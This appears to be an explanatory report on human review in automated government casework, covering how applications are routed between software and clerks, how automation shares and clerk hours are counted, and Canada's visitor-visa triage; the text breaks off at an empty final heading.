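# Human review in automated government casework: automation share, clerk time and deference

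## What human review in automated casework means

Government agencies decide millions of applications for benefits, visas, permits and tax refunds, and many agencies now use software to make part of the decision. Human review means that an official checks what the software has recommended or partly decided before the decision takes effect. Agencies call this official a caseworker, an officer or an adjudicator. This report uses "clerk" for anyone who handles individual cases. Automated casework is older than the current interest in AI. Swedish agencies have automated decisions since the 1970s, according to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020). The agencies it surveyed used software that applied legislation people had translated into code, without AI.

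### One application, from filing to appeal

Anna, an invented applicant, loses her job at a bakery and claims unemployment benefit. Her claim follows the American route that *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes for real claimants.

She files online on 1 March. Intake software can reject an incomplete form and copy her answers into the case system. If she had filed on paper, a scanner with text recognition could have read most of the form, and a clerk would have typed in the rest.

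Data checks come next. Software compares the wages Anna stated with the wage records and writes to the bakery to ask why she left. The wages match, but the bakery answers after nine days that she resigned, which contradicts her claim that it laid her off. A routing rule, which sends each case to automatic decision, to review or to a clerk for full treatment, then takes her claim out of the automatic stream.

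Eligibility depends on whether Anna earned enough in the qualifying period and whether she lost her job through no fault of her own. Software handles the first test well because it requires only addition and a comparison. The second is easy if the employer agrees with Anna's account, but if it does not, a clerk has to phone both sides and perhaps wait for a document. In US food aid, by contrast, federal regulations require an interview with every applicant, so a clerk is involved even in undisputed cases.

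On 29 March the clerk decides that the bakery dismissed Anna and grants the benefit. Software could have made that decision if the case were undisputed. It can also produce the notice by filling a template with the amount and the appeal instructions, but in a disputed case the clerk writes the reasons. If the bakery appeals, an administrative law judge hears the case, and software can do little more than assemble the file.

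Anna's clerk spent 10 minutes reading the file, 25 on the phone and 20 deciding and writing. The handling time, meaning the minutes a clerk works on a case, was 55 minutes. The elapsed time, from application to decision, was 28 days.

### Four ways to divide the work

In the simplest division of work, software decides every application that passes its checks, and clerks handle the exceptions. Försäkringskassan, the Swedish social insurance agency, runs parental benefit this way. Software decides about 74% of incoming applications, according to the agency's *En verksamhet och en ekonomi i balans* (2026). Clerks process the exceptions manually, deciding from the file without a machine recommendation. Nobody reviews the software's decisions before they take effect. A clerk sees one later only if the applicant complains or it is in a quality sample, a random selection of decided cases that the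 agency checks again in full.

Software can also decide one question in a case and leave the rest to a clerk. Canada's immigration department lets software approve the eligibility of routine visitor visa applications from abroad, and an officer then assesses admissibility and makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*.

In a third arrangement, the software recommends an outcome for the whole case and a clerk approves or rejects it. Most people picture this when they hear of a human in the loop. Swedish sickness benefit comes close. For some claims, the system runs a set of checks and compiles the results for a clerk, who then decides the claim, but it doesn't recommend whether to grant or refuse it.

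In other cases, the software may only summarise or search, without deciding or recommending anything. The UK Home Office piloted two such tools for asylum claims, one that summarises interview transcripts and one that finds country policy (*Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process*, Home Office, 2025). Decision-makers must still read all the evidence, according to *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament.

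An agency often runs several of these designs at once. Försäkringskassan decides most parental benefit claims automatically, has clerks decide sickness benefit claims with automated checks, and processes new housing allowance applications by hand. Its clerks also handle every request to reconsider an earlier decision. The description "uses automation with human review" is therefore of little use to an applicant unless it specifies the benefit and the step.

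### Override and deference

Suppose Anna's agency had used recommendations. The software has only the bakery's coded answer, so it recommends refusal, but the file also holds a dismissal letter that Anna uploaded. A clerk who reads the letter and grants the benefit has made an override, a decision against the software's recommendation. A clerk who is unsure may pass the case to a senior colleague, which is re-routing. A clerk who would have granted the benefit on the file alone, but signs the refusal because the software recommended it, has shown deference.

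Deference is hard to detect from outside because clerks who agree with a machine would usually have reached the same decision without it. Suppose a clerk receives 100 recommendations and overrides five. In 92 of the other 95 cases, the clerk would have made the same decision unaided. The clerk deferred in the remaining three, but the agency's log doesn't distinguish them from the 92. A clerk who reads no files and rejects every twentieth recommendation could produce the same log, with the same 5% override rate. Measuring deference requires finding out what the clerk would have decided without the recommendation.

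Deference can be the right choice, because the machine may be correct where the clerk alone would have been wrong. Automation bias is narrower and more worrying. It is a tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The clerk who signs Anna's refusal with the dismissal letter open on the screen shows the first kind. The second can happen without a recommendation, for example when a summary leaves the letter out.

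### Three automation shares from one system

The automation share is the fraction of cases that software decides without a clerk. Agencies and vendors also publish percentages that count other things, and the figures differ widely. For example, a hypothetical office has 100 applications that each go through five steps: intake, data checks, eligibility, decision and notice.

Software takes 40 of the 100 applications through all five steps. In the other 60, it handles intake, data checks and notice, while a clerk handles eligibility and decision. Software therefore does 40 × 5 + 60 × 3 = 380 of the 500 steps. In 50 of those 60 cases, the clerk also has a machine recommendation on the screen, so 90 of the 100 applicants have a machine decision or recommendation in their file.

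| What the office counts | Automated | Total | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cases that software decides without a clerk | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Steps that software does without a clerk | 380 | 500 | 76% |
| Cases with a machine decision or recommendation | 90 | 100 | 90% |

All three figures are correct, but only the 40% is an automation share in the strict sense. An outsider who mistook the 90% for the automation share would conclude that clerks decide 10% of cases, when they decide 60%.

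The 13 agencies in the Swedish National Audit Office's survey made 148 million decisions in 2019. Of these, 137 million (93%) belonged to automated decision-making processes, but software alone made 121 million (82%). A person took part in the other 16 million decisions that belonged to automated processes.

An automation rate depends on which decisions are included in the total. When the Swedish government asked Försäkringskassan to report changes in its degree of automation, the agency replied that it has no fixed definition of the term. One example is sickness benefit qualifying income, the income estimate that sets the level of several Swedish benefits. Software settles about 85% of all these decisions by leaving the existing figure unchanged, but it can decide about 20% of the cases where somebody has to investigate the income. Either figure could be reported as the automation rate.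 For housing allowance, clerks process the applications, while software does about 90% of the later reconciliations, in which the agency settles the final amount. Most child allowance payments go out automatically and never enter the case statistics, so the published figure of 30% automated decisions covers only the remaining cases.

The automation share can even change when the work does not. When the agency changed systems for its housing supplement in 2025, it began counting recalculations and withdrawals that software had already been handling, which raised the reported number of incoming cases.

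### Why agencies automate, and why they keep clerks

Agencies usually automate casework because they cannot clear a backlog by hiring. Ho and colleagues report that early in the pandemic, regular US unemployment claims ran at 11 to 33 times the volume of the preceding three months. Minnesota officials had about 1,500 employees and estimated that they needed about 4,000, a level they called impractical. New clerks also slow an office down at first. Training officially takes six to eight weeks but takes much longer in practice, and after California hired in a hurry, some tasks took its agency two to five times as long because experienced staff were busy teaching. Agencies also automate for consistency, since every case passes through the same automatic checks. The Swedish National Audit Office credited automation with more uniform processing and, for parental benefit, with lower administrative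 costs. However, Sweden's social insurance inspectorate found, in a report that Försäkringskassan summarised in 2026, that the wording of the rules, a shortage of reliable digital data and the upkeep of old IT systems all restrict further automation.

Clerks remain partly because the law requires them, as with the US rules that reserve benefit determinations for civil servants, and partly because software repeats its mistakes at scale. Michigan's fraud detection system accused nearly 40,000 benefit applicants of fraud, and Ho and colleagues cite an error rate of 93%. Outdated data also causes errors. The Swedish National Audit Office reports in *Determining the SGI* (2026) that about 7.5 million of the 9 million Swedish income decisions each year reuse an earlier figure with limited checks, and that applicants often confirm details that are no longer true. Its *Out-of-date income details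 in SGI decisions* (2026) estimates that benefits are too low in around 40,000 cases a year as a result. Clerks are also kept for accountability, because somebody has to be able to explain a refusal and answer for it. The 2020 audit found unclear responsibility for automated processes and, in some cases, no readable record of how the software had reached a decision. But clerks can be unreliable too. US food aid offices, where a clerk interviews applicants, got 45% of their denials wrong in 2023, either in substance or in procedure.

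### Handling time and elapsed time

Most published "processing times" are elapsed times. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, measures the processing time of immigration forms from the date the agency receives a form to the date it decides. The Swedish term is easier to misread, because Försäkringskassan's word for elapsed time, *handläggningstid*, literally means "handling time". It also covers the period from the arrival of the application to the decision, in days.

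The time an officer spends working on a case and the time the case takes from start to finish differ by orders of magnitude. Figures in the National Law Review on American petitions for temporary work visas allow a rough comparison. Officers' output fell from 0.97 petitions an hour to 0.64 in the years up to fiscal 2018, so the average work per petition rose from about 62 minutes to about 94. In September 2019 a petition took 3.7 months from start to finish, or about 16 working weeks. Ninety-four minutes is about a quarter of one percent of that time, and the rest goes to waiting for a clerk to become free, for a document or for a reply. The dates do not quite match, but no plausible correction would close a gap of that size.

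Saving clerk time does not necessarily shorten applicants' waits. For example, if an office receives and closes 50 cases a day and has 5,000 in the queue, a new applicant waits 100 working days. Suppose a tool then cuts handling time from 60 minutes to 30. If all the clerks stay, the office closes 100 cases a day and clears the queue in 100 working days. If the agency moves half of them to other work, the office still closes 50 cases a day and a new applicant still waits 100 working days, even though each clerk works twice as fast.

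Average elapsed time can also rise while an office is reducing its backlog. The average for Försäkringskassan's repayment claims, through which the agency recovers money it should not have paid, reached 352 days in February 2026. The agency says this was because it had closed a larger number of old cases, whose long waits counted toward the average in the month they closed. The number of open cases was falling at the same time.

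Automation distorts the average in the other direction. Parental benefit has a short average elapsed time because software decides most applications, but those that went to clerks in 2025 took about 30 days, the agency's target. If software decided its 74% of applications on the day they were made and the other 26% took 30 days, the average would be just under eight days. Clerks would be working no faster, and parents whose claims went to them would still wait a month.

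## How applications are sorted between machine and clerk

The routing rule affects how long an applicant waits, and it applies before anyone has considered whether she qualifies.

### Rules, scores and confidence

The simplest routing rule is a list of if-then conditions that staff write themselves. Anna's unemployment claim went to a clerk under one such condition, which applies when the employer contradicts the applicant. *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, a web page from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), gives a similar example, in which an application that needs additional documents goes to an officer. Anyone who can read the conditions can check them. But staff have to think of every condition in advance, and a plain list can't weigh one thing against another, so an applicant with a one-dollar mismatch in her wages goes to a clerk just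 as an applicant who invented an employer does.

A risk score weighs factors against each other. An office might give three points for a new bank account, two for an employer it has no record of and one for a late filing, then send every application with four or more points to a clerk. The UK's former streaming tool for visit visas sorted applications into three risk groups. A score ranks applications, but it doesn't measure how often applications with a given total turn out to be wrong.

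Software that learns from past cases can attach a probability to its answer, which engineers call its confidence. Canada's visitor visa models do this with a decision tree. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* describes the method, based on documents that the government released under access-to-information law. The software tries millions of combinations of applicants' characteristics in old files to find those that reliably went with approval or refusal. It then produces a series of either-or questions that sorts each application into exactly one group. If officers approved 1,980 of the 2,000 past applications in a group, a rule that approves everyone in that group has a confidence of 99%.

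That 99% measures how often the rule agrees with past officers, not how often it is right. If those officers wrongly approved 40 of the 1,980, the rule repeats their mistakes and its confidence is still 99%.

### Moving the threshold

To sort applications, the office sets a threshold, which is the highest probability of error it will accept. Software decides the applications below the threshold, and the rest go to clerks. The table uses invented figures to show what happens to 1,000 applications as an office raises the threshold.

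| Software decides if its error risk is below | Applications that software decides (automation share) | Wrong decisions among them | Error rate of automated cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 400 (40%) | 2 | 0.5% |
| 3% | 600 (60%) | 6 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 800 (80%) | 16 | 2.0% |
| No limit | 1,000 (100%) | 56 | 5.6% |

Each step down the table moves 200 applications from clerks to the machine and adds mistakes. The last column understates the effect of this change. Raising the limit from 3% to 10% increases the error rate from 1% to 2%, but the machine decides 10 of the 200 added applications wrongly, which is 5%. To judge whether the change was sensible, the office should compare that 5% with the clerks' error rate on the same 200 applications.

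### The price of a review

The standard way to choose a threshold comes from pattern recognition. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best rule for a machine with a reject option, meaning that it may decline to classify an item. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the version that assigns a cost to each outcome.

For casework, the rule compares the expected cost of two choices. Let *m* be the probability that the software gets this application wrong, *c* the probability that a clerk would get it wrong, *L* the cost of a wrong decision and *R* the cost of a review. Letting software decide costs *m* × *L* on average. A review costs *R* every time, plus *c* × *L* on average for the clerk's own mistakes. Software should therefore decide when

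*m* × *L* < *R* + *c* × *L*

and dividing both sides by *L* gives

*m* < *R* / *L* + *c*

If a review costs £5, a wrong decision costs £500 and clerks never err, an application should go to a clerk when the machine's chance of error is above 5/500, or 1%. If clerks err in 2% of cases, the threshold rises to 3%. Chow's model puts a fixed cost on each item the machine declines to decide, which amounts to assuming that clerks never err.

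For example, with perfect clerks, the office in the table pays £4,000 per 1,000 applications at the 1% limit (for two wrong decisions and 600 reviews) and £5,000 at the 3% limit. With clerks who err in 2% of cases, it pays £10,000 at the 1% limit, £9,000 at 3% and £11,000 at 10%. Sending every application to these clerks would cost £15,000.

Under this formula, a review pays for itself only if the clerk is more accurate than the software, however high the stakes, so the common argument that high stakes call for a human is incomplete. If a wrong decision cost £50,000 instead of £500, *R* / *L* would fall to 0.01%, but the threshold would still be 2.01%, because clerks would still err in 2% of cases. A clerk who signs every recommendation has the same error rate as the software, so the office pays £5 a case without preventing any errors.

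The costs of wrong decisions are hard to estimate. A wrong refusal can leave someone unable to pay the rent, while a wrong grant may cost the agency a few hundred pounds that it can try to recover. If the office valued these errors at £2,000 and £200, and clerks made no mistakes, the thresholds would be 0.25% for refusals and 2.5% for grants. The cost of a review also varies. The model in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) allows the fee for consulting an expert to differ from case to case, which would suit an office where one review takes two minutes and another takes three phone calls.

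### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold sends clerks the applications that are hardest for the software, but clerks aren't always good at those. For example, software might get 80% of late claims right and clerks only 70%, because the deadline rules are intricate. On disputed dismissals, software might get 85% right and clerks 95%, because clerks can phone the employer. A threshold of 82% would send the late claims to clerks and leave the dismissals with the software, so each type of case would go to whichever is less accurate on it.

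Learning-to-defer methods train the routing on the clerk's record as well as the software's. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) distinguishes them from simple abstention because they usually model the performance of the person who takes over. The optimal rule in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is to hand over the case if the human is more likely to be right than the software's best answer, which is the cost rule with the cost of review set to zero.

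To train software to sort applications between machine and clerk, an agency needs old cases that include the application, the clerk's decision and the correct decision. The correct decision is the hardest to obtain, since a file normally records only what somebody decided. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the usual design. The software produces a score for each possible decision and another for handing the case to a human. Training raises the score of the correct decision on every case, but raises the handover score only on cases the human got right. If the handover score is the highest on a new case, the case goes to the human.

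Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, object that existing methods need training cases labelled by every expert, and costly retraining whenever the experts change. An office with high staff turnover would have to retrain repeatedly. Their method has the software list the plausible answers to a case, and the router then picks the expert who is best at telling those answers apart. In tests on two image collections, this reduced the labels needed from each expert by up to 91.3% without losing accuracy when data were scarce.

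A clerk's accuracy can also change within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Their own router tracks whether a person's recent answers were right and sends that person fewer cases when accuracy drops. It outperformed standard learning-to-defer methods in tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, but the experts were simulated. A benefits office using this method would need to learn quickly whether its clerks' recent decisions were correct, but an appeal can take months.

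Even with more data, the router is limited because it works only from the application, while the clerk may learn things that aren't in it. In a hypothetical group of disputed dismissals, the software is right 80% of the time. The employer answers the phone in half the cases. Clerks are right in 95% of those and 55% of the rest, an average of 75%, so the router leaves the whole group with the software. Handing over only the cases where the employer would answer would raise accuracy to 87.5%, but the router can't identify them beforehand. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a router without the human's extra information cannot in general match the ideal one. They also describe the opposite problem, that a router able to identify everything an expert does better may have learned so much of what the expert knows that the expert is no longer needed.

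### Canada's visitor visas: software can approve but not refuse

*AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a February briefing note for the minister from Canada's immigration department (IRCC), states that none of the department's automated systems can refuse an application or recommend a refusal to an officer. This is stricter than the cost formula, which would allow software to refuse applications if it erred less often than clerks. IRCC began using such systems to sort online visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018. In January 2022 it updated the models for those two countries and added a third for all other countries.

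The system first applies rules written by officers, then the decision tree's rules. According to Meurrens Law, the Beijing office drew up the officer-written rules for the China model from statistics, industry trends and past files. If an application is routine, the system approves its eligibility. IRCC (2022) gives the example of applications from certain people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years. Eligibility covers matters such as whether the applicant has enough money for the trip and will leave afterwards. An officer then checks admissibility, meaning security and criminal background, and makes the final decision, which can overturn the eligibility approval. If an application isn't routine, the system sorts it by complexity and an officer assesses all of it.

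The department claims that the system makes eligibility assessment of simple files 87% faster. An officer still decides every application, so the automation share for these visas is zero in the strict sense. According to the Government of Canada, software makes the final approval decision on some applications in two other Canadian programmes: the electronic travel authorization, which most visa-exempt travellers need before they fly, and a temporary measure for Ukrainians.

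*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the department's impact assessment of the visitor visa system and a peer review by Canada's National Research Council. The reviewers praised the system's decision tree for its transparency but recommended experiments with more complex models. The department kept the tree because it is easier to explain.

One-sided automation protects applicants from a refusal that no person has considered. If the software misjudges a good application, the applicant loses a quick approval but still gets a full assessment. The officer who checks admissibility also has a chance to notice when the software has wrongly passed a bad application.

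Applicants can still face delay, because a person whose application the system wrongly treats as complex joins a slower queue. The impact assessment rates the system's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Das and colleagues contrast this rating with posts by applicants who had received a time-sensitive job offer or wanted their parents present for a birth. Yameena Ansari, a lawyer, says in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* that applicants have no formal way to challenge a misclassification and can rarely tell how their file moved through the system. The same article reports that no independent review comparable to an earlier parliamentary inquiry into study permits has examined whether the triage produces uneven outcomes.

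### When a missing approval looks like a warning

An officer who receives an application without an automatic approval can infer that it is more likely than average to be refused. Suppose officers would refuse 200 of 1,000 applications after a full assessment. The software approves the eligibility of 500, including 5 that officers would have refused. The other 500 then contain 195 of the 200, so the refusal rate among them is 39% instead of 20%. Most of those applicants still qualify, but officers who refuse people this often may come to read each new file with suspicion.

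According to the February 2026 note, officers are trained to understand that a missing automatic approval does not mean they should refuse. For visitor visas, the department also withholds the sorting rules and the system's analysis from officers, as Das and colleagues report from the impact assessment. Officers can presumably still tell which applications lack an automatic approval, because those arrive with eligibility undecided.

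For work permits inside Canada, officers get more information. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) reports that they receive a spreadsheet with the triage result for each application. Their manual describes the groups as administrative and states that they give no guidance on risk. But the same assessment lists known admissibility concerns among the sorting criteria, so the groups must carry some information about risk. A quality assurance process monitors whether officers would make the same positive eligibility decisions as the tools. This tests the approvals but can't show whether the other triage results make officers harsher.

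Some immigration lawyers believe that high-risk flags influence officers. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed told New Canadian Media that officers become more likely to search for reasons to refuse a flagged file. She based this on her experience with refused clients and had no comparison of flagged and unflagged files. She also said she had seen risk-indicator language in officers' notes only a handful of times among thousands of cases. The effect may be rare, or the notes may not show it.

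Since 2023 the department has also used software that finds patterns in confirmed fraud and uses them to identify new applications that may need verification. The results don't go directly to the officers who decide applications, and the note describes a two-step human process as a safeguard against refusals based only on the software's flag. A ban on automated refusals therefore still allows software to select people for extra scrutiny.

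### What breaks routing

A typing error can make any routing method fail. If a clerk enters 2022 instead of 2012 as the year of an applicant's last Canadian visa, a complex application can look routine to the software. The software's confidence doesn't fall, because nothing in the data looks wrong. An empty field for previous refusals can cause a similar error if the software treats it as zero. IRCC says it checks its work permit tools' data for missing, outdated and inconsistent values and doesn't use low-quality data. Entries that are plausible but false, like the outdated incomes that Swedish applicants confirm, are hard to catch with such checks.

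The department keeps its rules secret partly to prevent fraud, because applicants who know the rules can fit their answers to them. People still try to guess the rules. Das and colleagues collected more than 3,200 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. About 5% fell into groups specific to visitor visas, where people asked how large a bank balance to show, whether an American visa speeds things up and whether a family should apply together. The posts quoted in the paper read like attempts to find out how much evidence is enough, but they don't prove that anyone has gamed the triage. Secrecy also keeps honest applicants from learning how much evidence they need. Rules that draw on an agency's own records, such as an earlier visa, should be harder to game than rules about a bank balance, which a relative can temporarily increase.

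Routing rules also go out of date as the applicants change. After a war, a new fraud scheme or a change in visa policy, a group that officers once approved 99% of the time may merit approval only 90% of the time. The National Research Council endorsed retraining the Canadian models every three months, and IRCC staff control each update. But once software approves a group automatically, officers stop assessing its eligibility, so the agency no longer collects the decisions that would reveal the change. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* describes the same gap in deferral generally, where the losses of experts who weren't consulted are usually unavailable. If the agency adds automatic approvals to the training data as correct decisions, the data will appear to confirm the rule. According to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), Canada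 redirects some applications that qualify for automatic approval to full human review, which provides some of the missing decisions.

The cost rule also assumes that the software's risk estimates are calibrated, meaning that an error risk of 1% corresponds to one error in 100 cases. If the software reports 1% for a group of 10,000 applications when the true figure is 4%, the office with £5 reviews, £500 mistakes and a 2% clerk error rate will automate the group. Mistakes will then cost it £20 per application, whereas clerks would have cost £15, including their own mistakes, so the office loses £50,000 without noticing. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for the different outcomes.

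Under-sampling, a common training technique covered in the National Research Council's review, can distort these probabilities. Refusals are a fairly small share of the data behind Canada's visitor visa models, and analysts with data like this often discard some of the approvals to give the software a more even mix. If a group has 990 approvals and 10 refusals, and analysts keep one approval in nine, 110 approvals and 10 refusals remain. The apparent confidence of a rule that approves the group then falls from 99% to about 92%, so analysts have to convert the figure back before they set a threshold.

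Estimates can be right on average and still be wrong for a particular group. If 9,000 applications have a true error risk of 0.5% and another 1,000 have a risk of 5.5%, the error rate across all 10,000 is 1%. Software that reports 1% for everyone will pass a calibration check on the total. But if only applications with an estimated risk above 3% go to a clerk, the software will decide all 10,000, including the 1,000 that a clerk should have reviewed. If those 1,000 come from people with irregular earnings, they will keep getting wrong decisions at the higher rate until someone counts their errors separately.

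## How the automation share changes clerk hours

Clerk hours depend on how many applications the routing rule sends to automatic decision, to review and to full manual processing, and on how long clerks then spend on each one. An agency that automates 60% of its cases can therefore save much less than 60% of its clerks' time.

### The workload formula

Courts already plan staffing from case counts and minutes. The Indiana courts (2024) multiply the number of cases filed by the average time a case of that type takes (its case weight), then divide the result by the 77,745 minutes a judge has for casework each year. For the underlying study, completed in 2016, 472 of the state's 475 judicial officers tracked their time.

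An office that automates some of its decisions needs extra terms for the work that remains:

clerk minutes = *N* × [*b* × (*t_r* + *p* × *t_f*) + *c* × *t_c* + *a* × *s* × *t_s* + *k* × *t_k*]

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| *N* | Number of applications |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | Shares that software decides, that clerks review and that clerks process fully by hand (together 100%) |
| *p* | Share of reviewed cases that the reviewer re-routes to full handling |
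| *s* | Share of automated cases in the quality sample |
| *k* | Share of all cases that return, on appeal or for correction |
| *t_r*, *t_f* | Minutes for a review, and for full handling after re-routing |
| *t_c*, *t_s*, *t_k* | Minutes for a fully manual case, a sample check and a returned case |

*The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) sets out a similar account for companies' internal project reviews, with an added term for the staff time spent maintaining the software.

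### A 60% share that saves 27% of the hours

A hypothetical office receives 100,000 applications a year. Of these, 60,000 are simple and take a clerk 10 minutes each, while 40,000 are hard and take 40 minutes each. If clerks process every case by hand, the simple cases take 600,000 minutes and the hard ones 1.6 million, for a total of 2.2 million minutes, or 22 minutes per case. At Indiana's figure of 77,745 minutes per worker per year, the office needs about 28 clerks.

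The office then automates every simple case. Its automation share is 60%, but clerk time falls by only 27%, to 1.6 million minutes. The average case that reaches a clerk now takes 40 minutes instead of 22. A clerk therefore closes 1.5 cases an hour instead of 2.7, and a manager who looks only at that number will think the clerks have slowed down.

This is the case-mix effect. The clerks' remaining share of the work equals their share of the cases times the average length of those cases, divided by the average length of all cases before automation. Here that is 40% × 40/22, or 73%. Canale proves that if longer cases are more likely to go to people, people keep at least as large a share of the hours as of the cases. In his example, people keep the 20% of cases that take twice the average time, so they keep 40% of the work. If those cases then take 50% longer than before, they take 60% of the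 original hours.

The effect reverses if software takes the long cases. Automating the 40,000 hard cases would give an automation share of 40% but save 73% of the hours. This could happen where cases take long because of arithmetic, such as adding up two years of irregular payslips. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a similar result by the economists Autor and Thompson, that automation raises the expertise a job demands if it removes the least expert tasks and lowers it if it removes the most expert ones.

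Breast cancer screening shows how the share of cases automated can differ from the share of time saved. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed German radiologists who could choose to work with software that tagged some examinations as normal. In the AI group, it tagged 59.4% of them. Radiologists still read these, but spent 39 seconds on average against 67 for the rest, so leaving them to the software would have saved about 46% of the reading time rather than 59%. However, the radiologists could see the tag and may have read faster because of it. Without the tag, the normal examinations might have taken up a larger share of the time.

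The UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), saw a similar pattern in its phone calls after years of moving simple queries online. Between 2019-20 and 2022-23, its advisers answered 22% fewer calls, but the average call grew from 11 minutes 24 seconds to 13 minutes 48 seconds, according to the National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024). Advisers therefore spent only 6% fewer hours on calls. A harder mix of queries could explain the longer calls, but the auditors also suggest that advisers may have become less efficient or that callers may have raised more issues once they got through.

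### Sampling, returns and upkeep

Cases that software decides still take some clerk time. If the office checks a 10% sample of them at 10 minutes each, the checks add 60,000 minutes and reduce the saving from 27% to 24.5%.

Some automated decisions also come back because the applicant appeals or somebody spots a mistake. If 2% of the automated cases return, that is 1,200 cases, so *k* is 1.2% of all applications. A returned case can take longer than the original decision because a clerk has to find out what went wrong and decide again. At 60 minutes each, returns add 72,000 minutes and the saving falls to about 21%.

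That figure slightly understates the saving from automation, because it assumes that clerks' own decisions on simple cases never came back. If 2% of those had also returned, the manual office would have needed the same 72,000 minutes, and automation would save 24%. A fair comparison needs the return rate for the same kind of case before automation.

An office can undercount returns because people often phone before they appeal. HMRC estimates that 72% of the calls it received in 2023-24 were "failure demand", up from 65% in 2018-19. The term covers calls caused by HMRC's own errors and delays, calls from people chasing progress, and calls about customers' mistakes. An office that logs such calls separately from its casework will report too low a *k* and overstate its saving.

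Upkeep also takes time, since somebody has to update the rules when the law changes and investigate when a data feed breaks. In the invented office, two full-time people on this work would cut the saving from 21% to 14%. Because much of the upkeep doesn't depend on the number of cases, a small programme can lose time by automating. In Canale's hypothetical example, a company carries out a type of review five times a month. The five reviews take 120 hours by hand and 174 with automation, including 66 hours of upkeep. At 95 reviews a month, the same system would save 7% of the time.

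*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) simulated how public-sector teams might use the time that automation frees. The model moved 92% of it to work that only people could do, mostly checking AI output, handling exceptions and taking responsibility for results. Because a model generated this allocation, the figure doesn't measure how much supervision real teams need.

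### When a review saves time

The office could instead have a clerk sign off on every simple case. A sign-off takes 3 minutes, and the clerk re-routes 15% of the cases to full handling, which takes another 10 minutes per case. The average simple case then needs 3 + 0.15 × 10 = 4.5 minutes, or 270,000 minutes for all 60,000. With the hard cases, the total is 1.87 million minutes, a saving of 15%.

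| How the office handles the 60,000 simple cases | Automation share | Clerk minutes for all cases | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full manual processing | 0% | 2,200,000 | |
| Software decides, with no further work | 60% | 1,600,000 | 27% |
| Software decides, clerks check a 10% sample | 60% | 1,660,000 | 24.5% |
| The same, and 2% of automated cases return | 60% | 1,732,000 | 21% |
| A clerk signs off on every case | 0% | 1,870,000 | 15% |

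A review saves time if the review and the expected re-routing together take less time than manual processing of the same cases. If *t_m* is the manual time, the condition is

*t_r* + *p* × *t_f* < *t_m*

If a re-routed case takes as long as it would have taken without the review, *t_f* equals *t_m*, and the condition becomes

*t_r* < (1 − *p*) × *t_m*

If cases take 10 minutes and reviewers re-route 15% of them, a review has to take less than 8.5 minutes to save clerk time. If they re-route half, it has to take less than 5. The limit is lower still if reviewers re-route mainly the harder cases. For example, if the re-routed 15% need 20 minutes each, the limit is 7 minutes. A re-routed case may take less time than usual if the reviewer finishes it herself, because she has already read part of the file. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) derives the same kind of condition for AI drafts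 in general, with the later correction of missed errors in place of re-routing.

Better software lowers *p*, but it doesn't remove the review. Even if reviewers never re-routed a case, the 3-minute sign-offs would take 180,000 minutes, and the office could save at most 19%. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) makes this argument about GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks. OpenAI announced that frontier models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. But if an expert reviews every output, the review time alone limits the speedup for GPT-5, a 2025 model, to 3.6 times. If the expert also redoes the work that fails, the speedup falls to between 1.12 and 1.39 times, according to the GDPval paper.

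The quickest way to raise the saving is to review less carefully. If clerks sign each simple case in 30 seconds and re-route none, the saving rises to 26%, at least until wrongly decided cases return for correction. In Lijo's model, a worker who believes the software's error rate is a tenth of its true value appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but fixing the extra errors takes so long that the total loss is 33.5 minutes. He also ran an experiment in which an AI model checked nine figures in each AI-written brief. When he understated the error rate tenfold, the model checked seven fewer figures per brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. The reviewer was software, so the result isn't evidence about clerks, but it illustrates why an office shouldn't assume that *k* stays the same when *t_r* falls.

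Lijo also suggests calculating how serious an error would have to be to justify a slower method. Signing off takes 4.5 more clerk minutes per simple case than plain automation, or 450 minutes per 100 cases. If this prevents the two errors that would otherwise have come back, the office spends 225 minutes for each error prevented. A returned case takes only 60 minutes, so the sign-off doesn't save clerk time overall. The argument for it has to rest on the harm errors do to applicants, and on errors that never come back because nobody appeals. Those errors add nothing to clerk minutes, so relying on the formula alone would favour a process in which the people harmed don't appeal.

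Some agencies keep the manual work and add a review to it. In US food aid, Arizona has a specialised team that checks some cases before the final decision. Each checked case takes both the clerk's and the reviewer's time, and the office recovers some of that time only if the review prevents later corrections. U.S. Digital Response's *Double check cases before final determination* calls the Arizona team extremely effective at catching errors early, but warns that such reviews add to the staff's burden and probably lengthen processing. It advises states to leave out cases likely to be error-free and to track how long cases sit in the review queue.

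### Waiting when clerks have enough time

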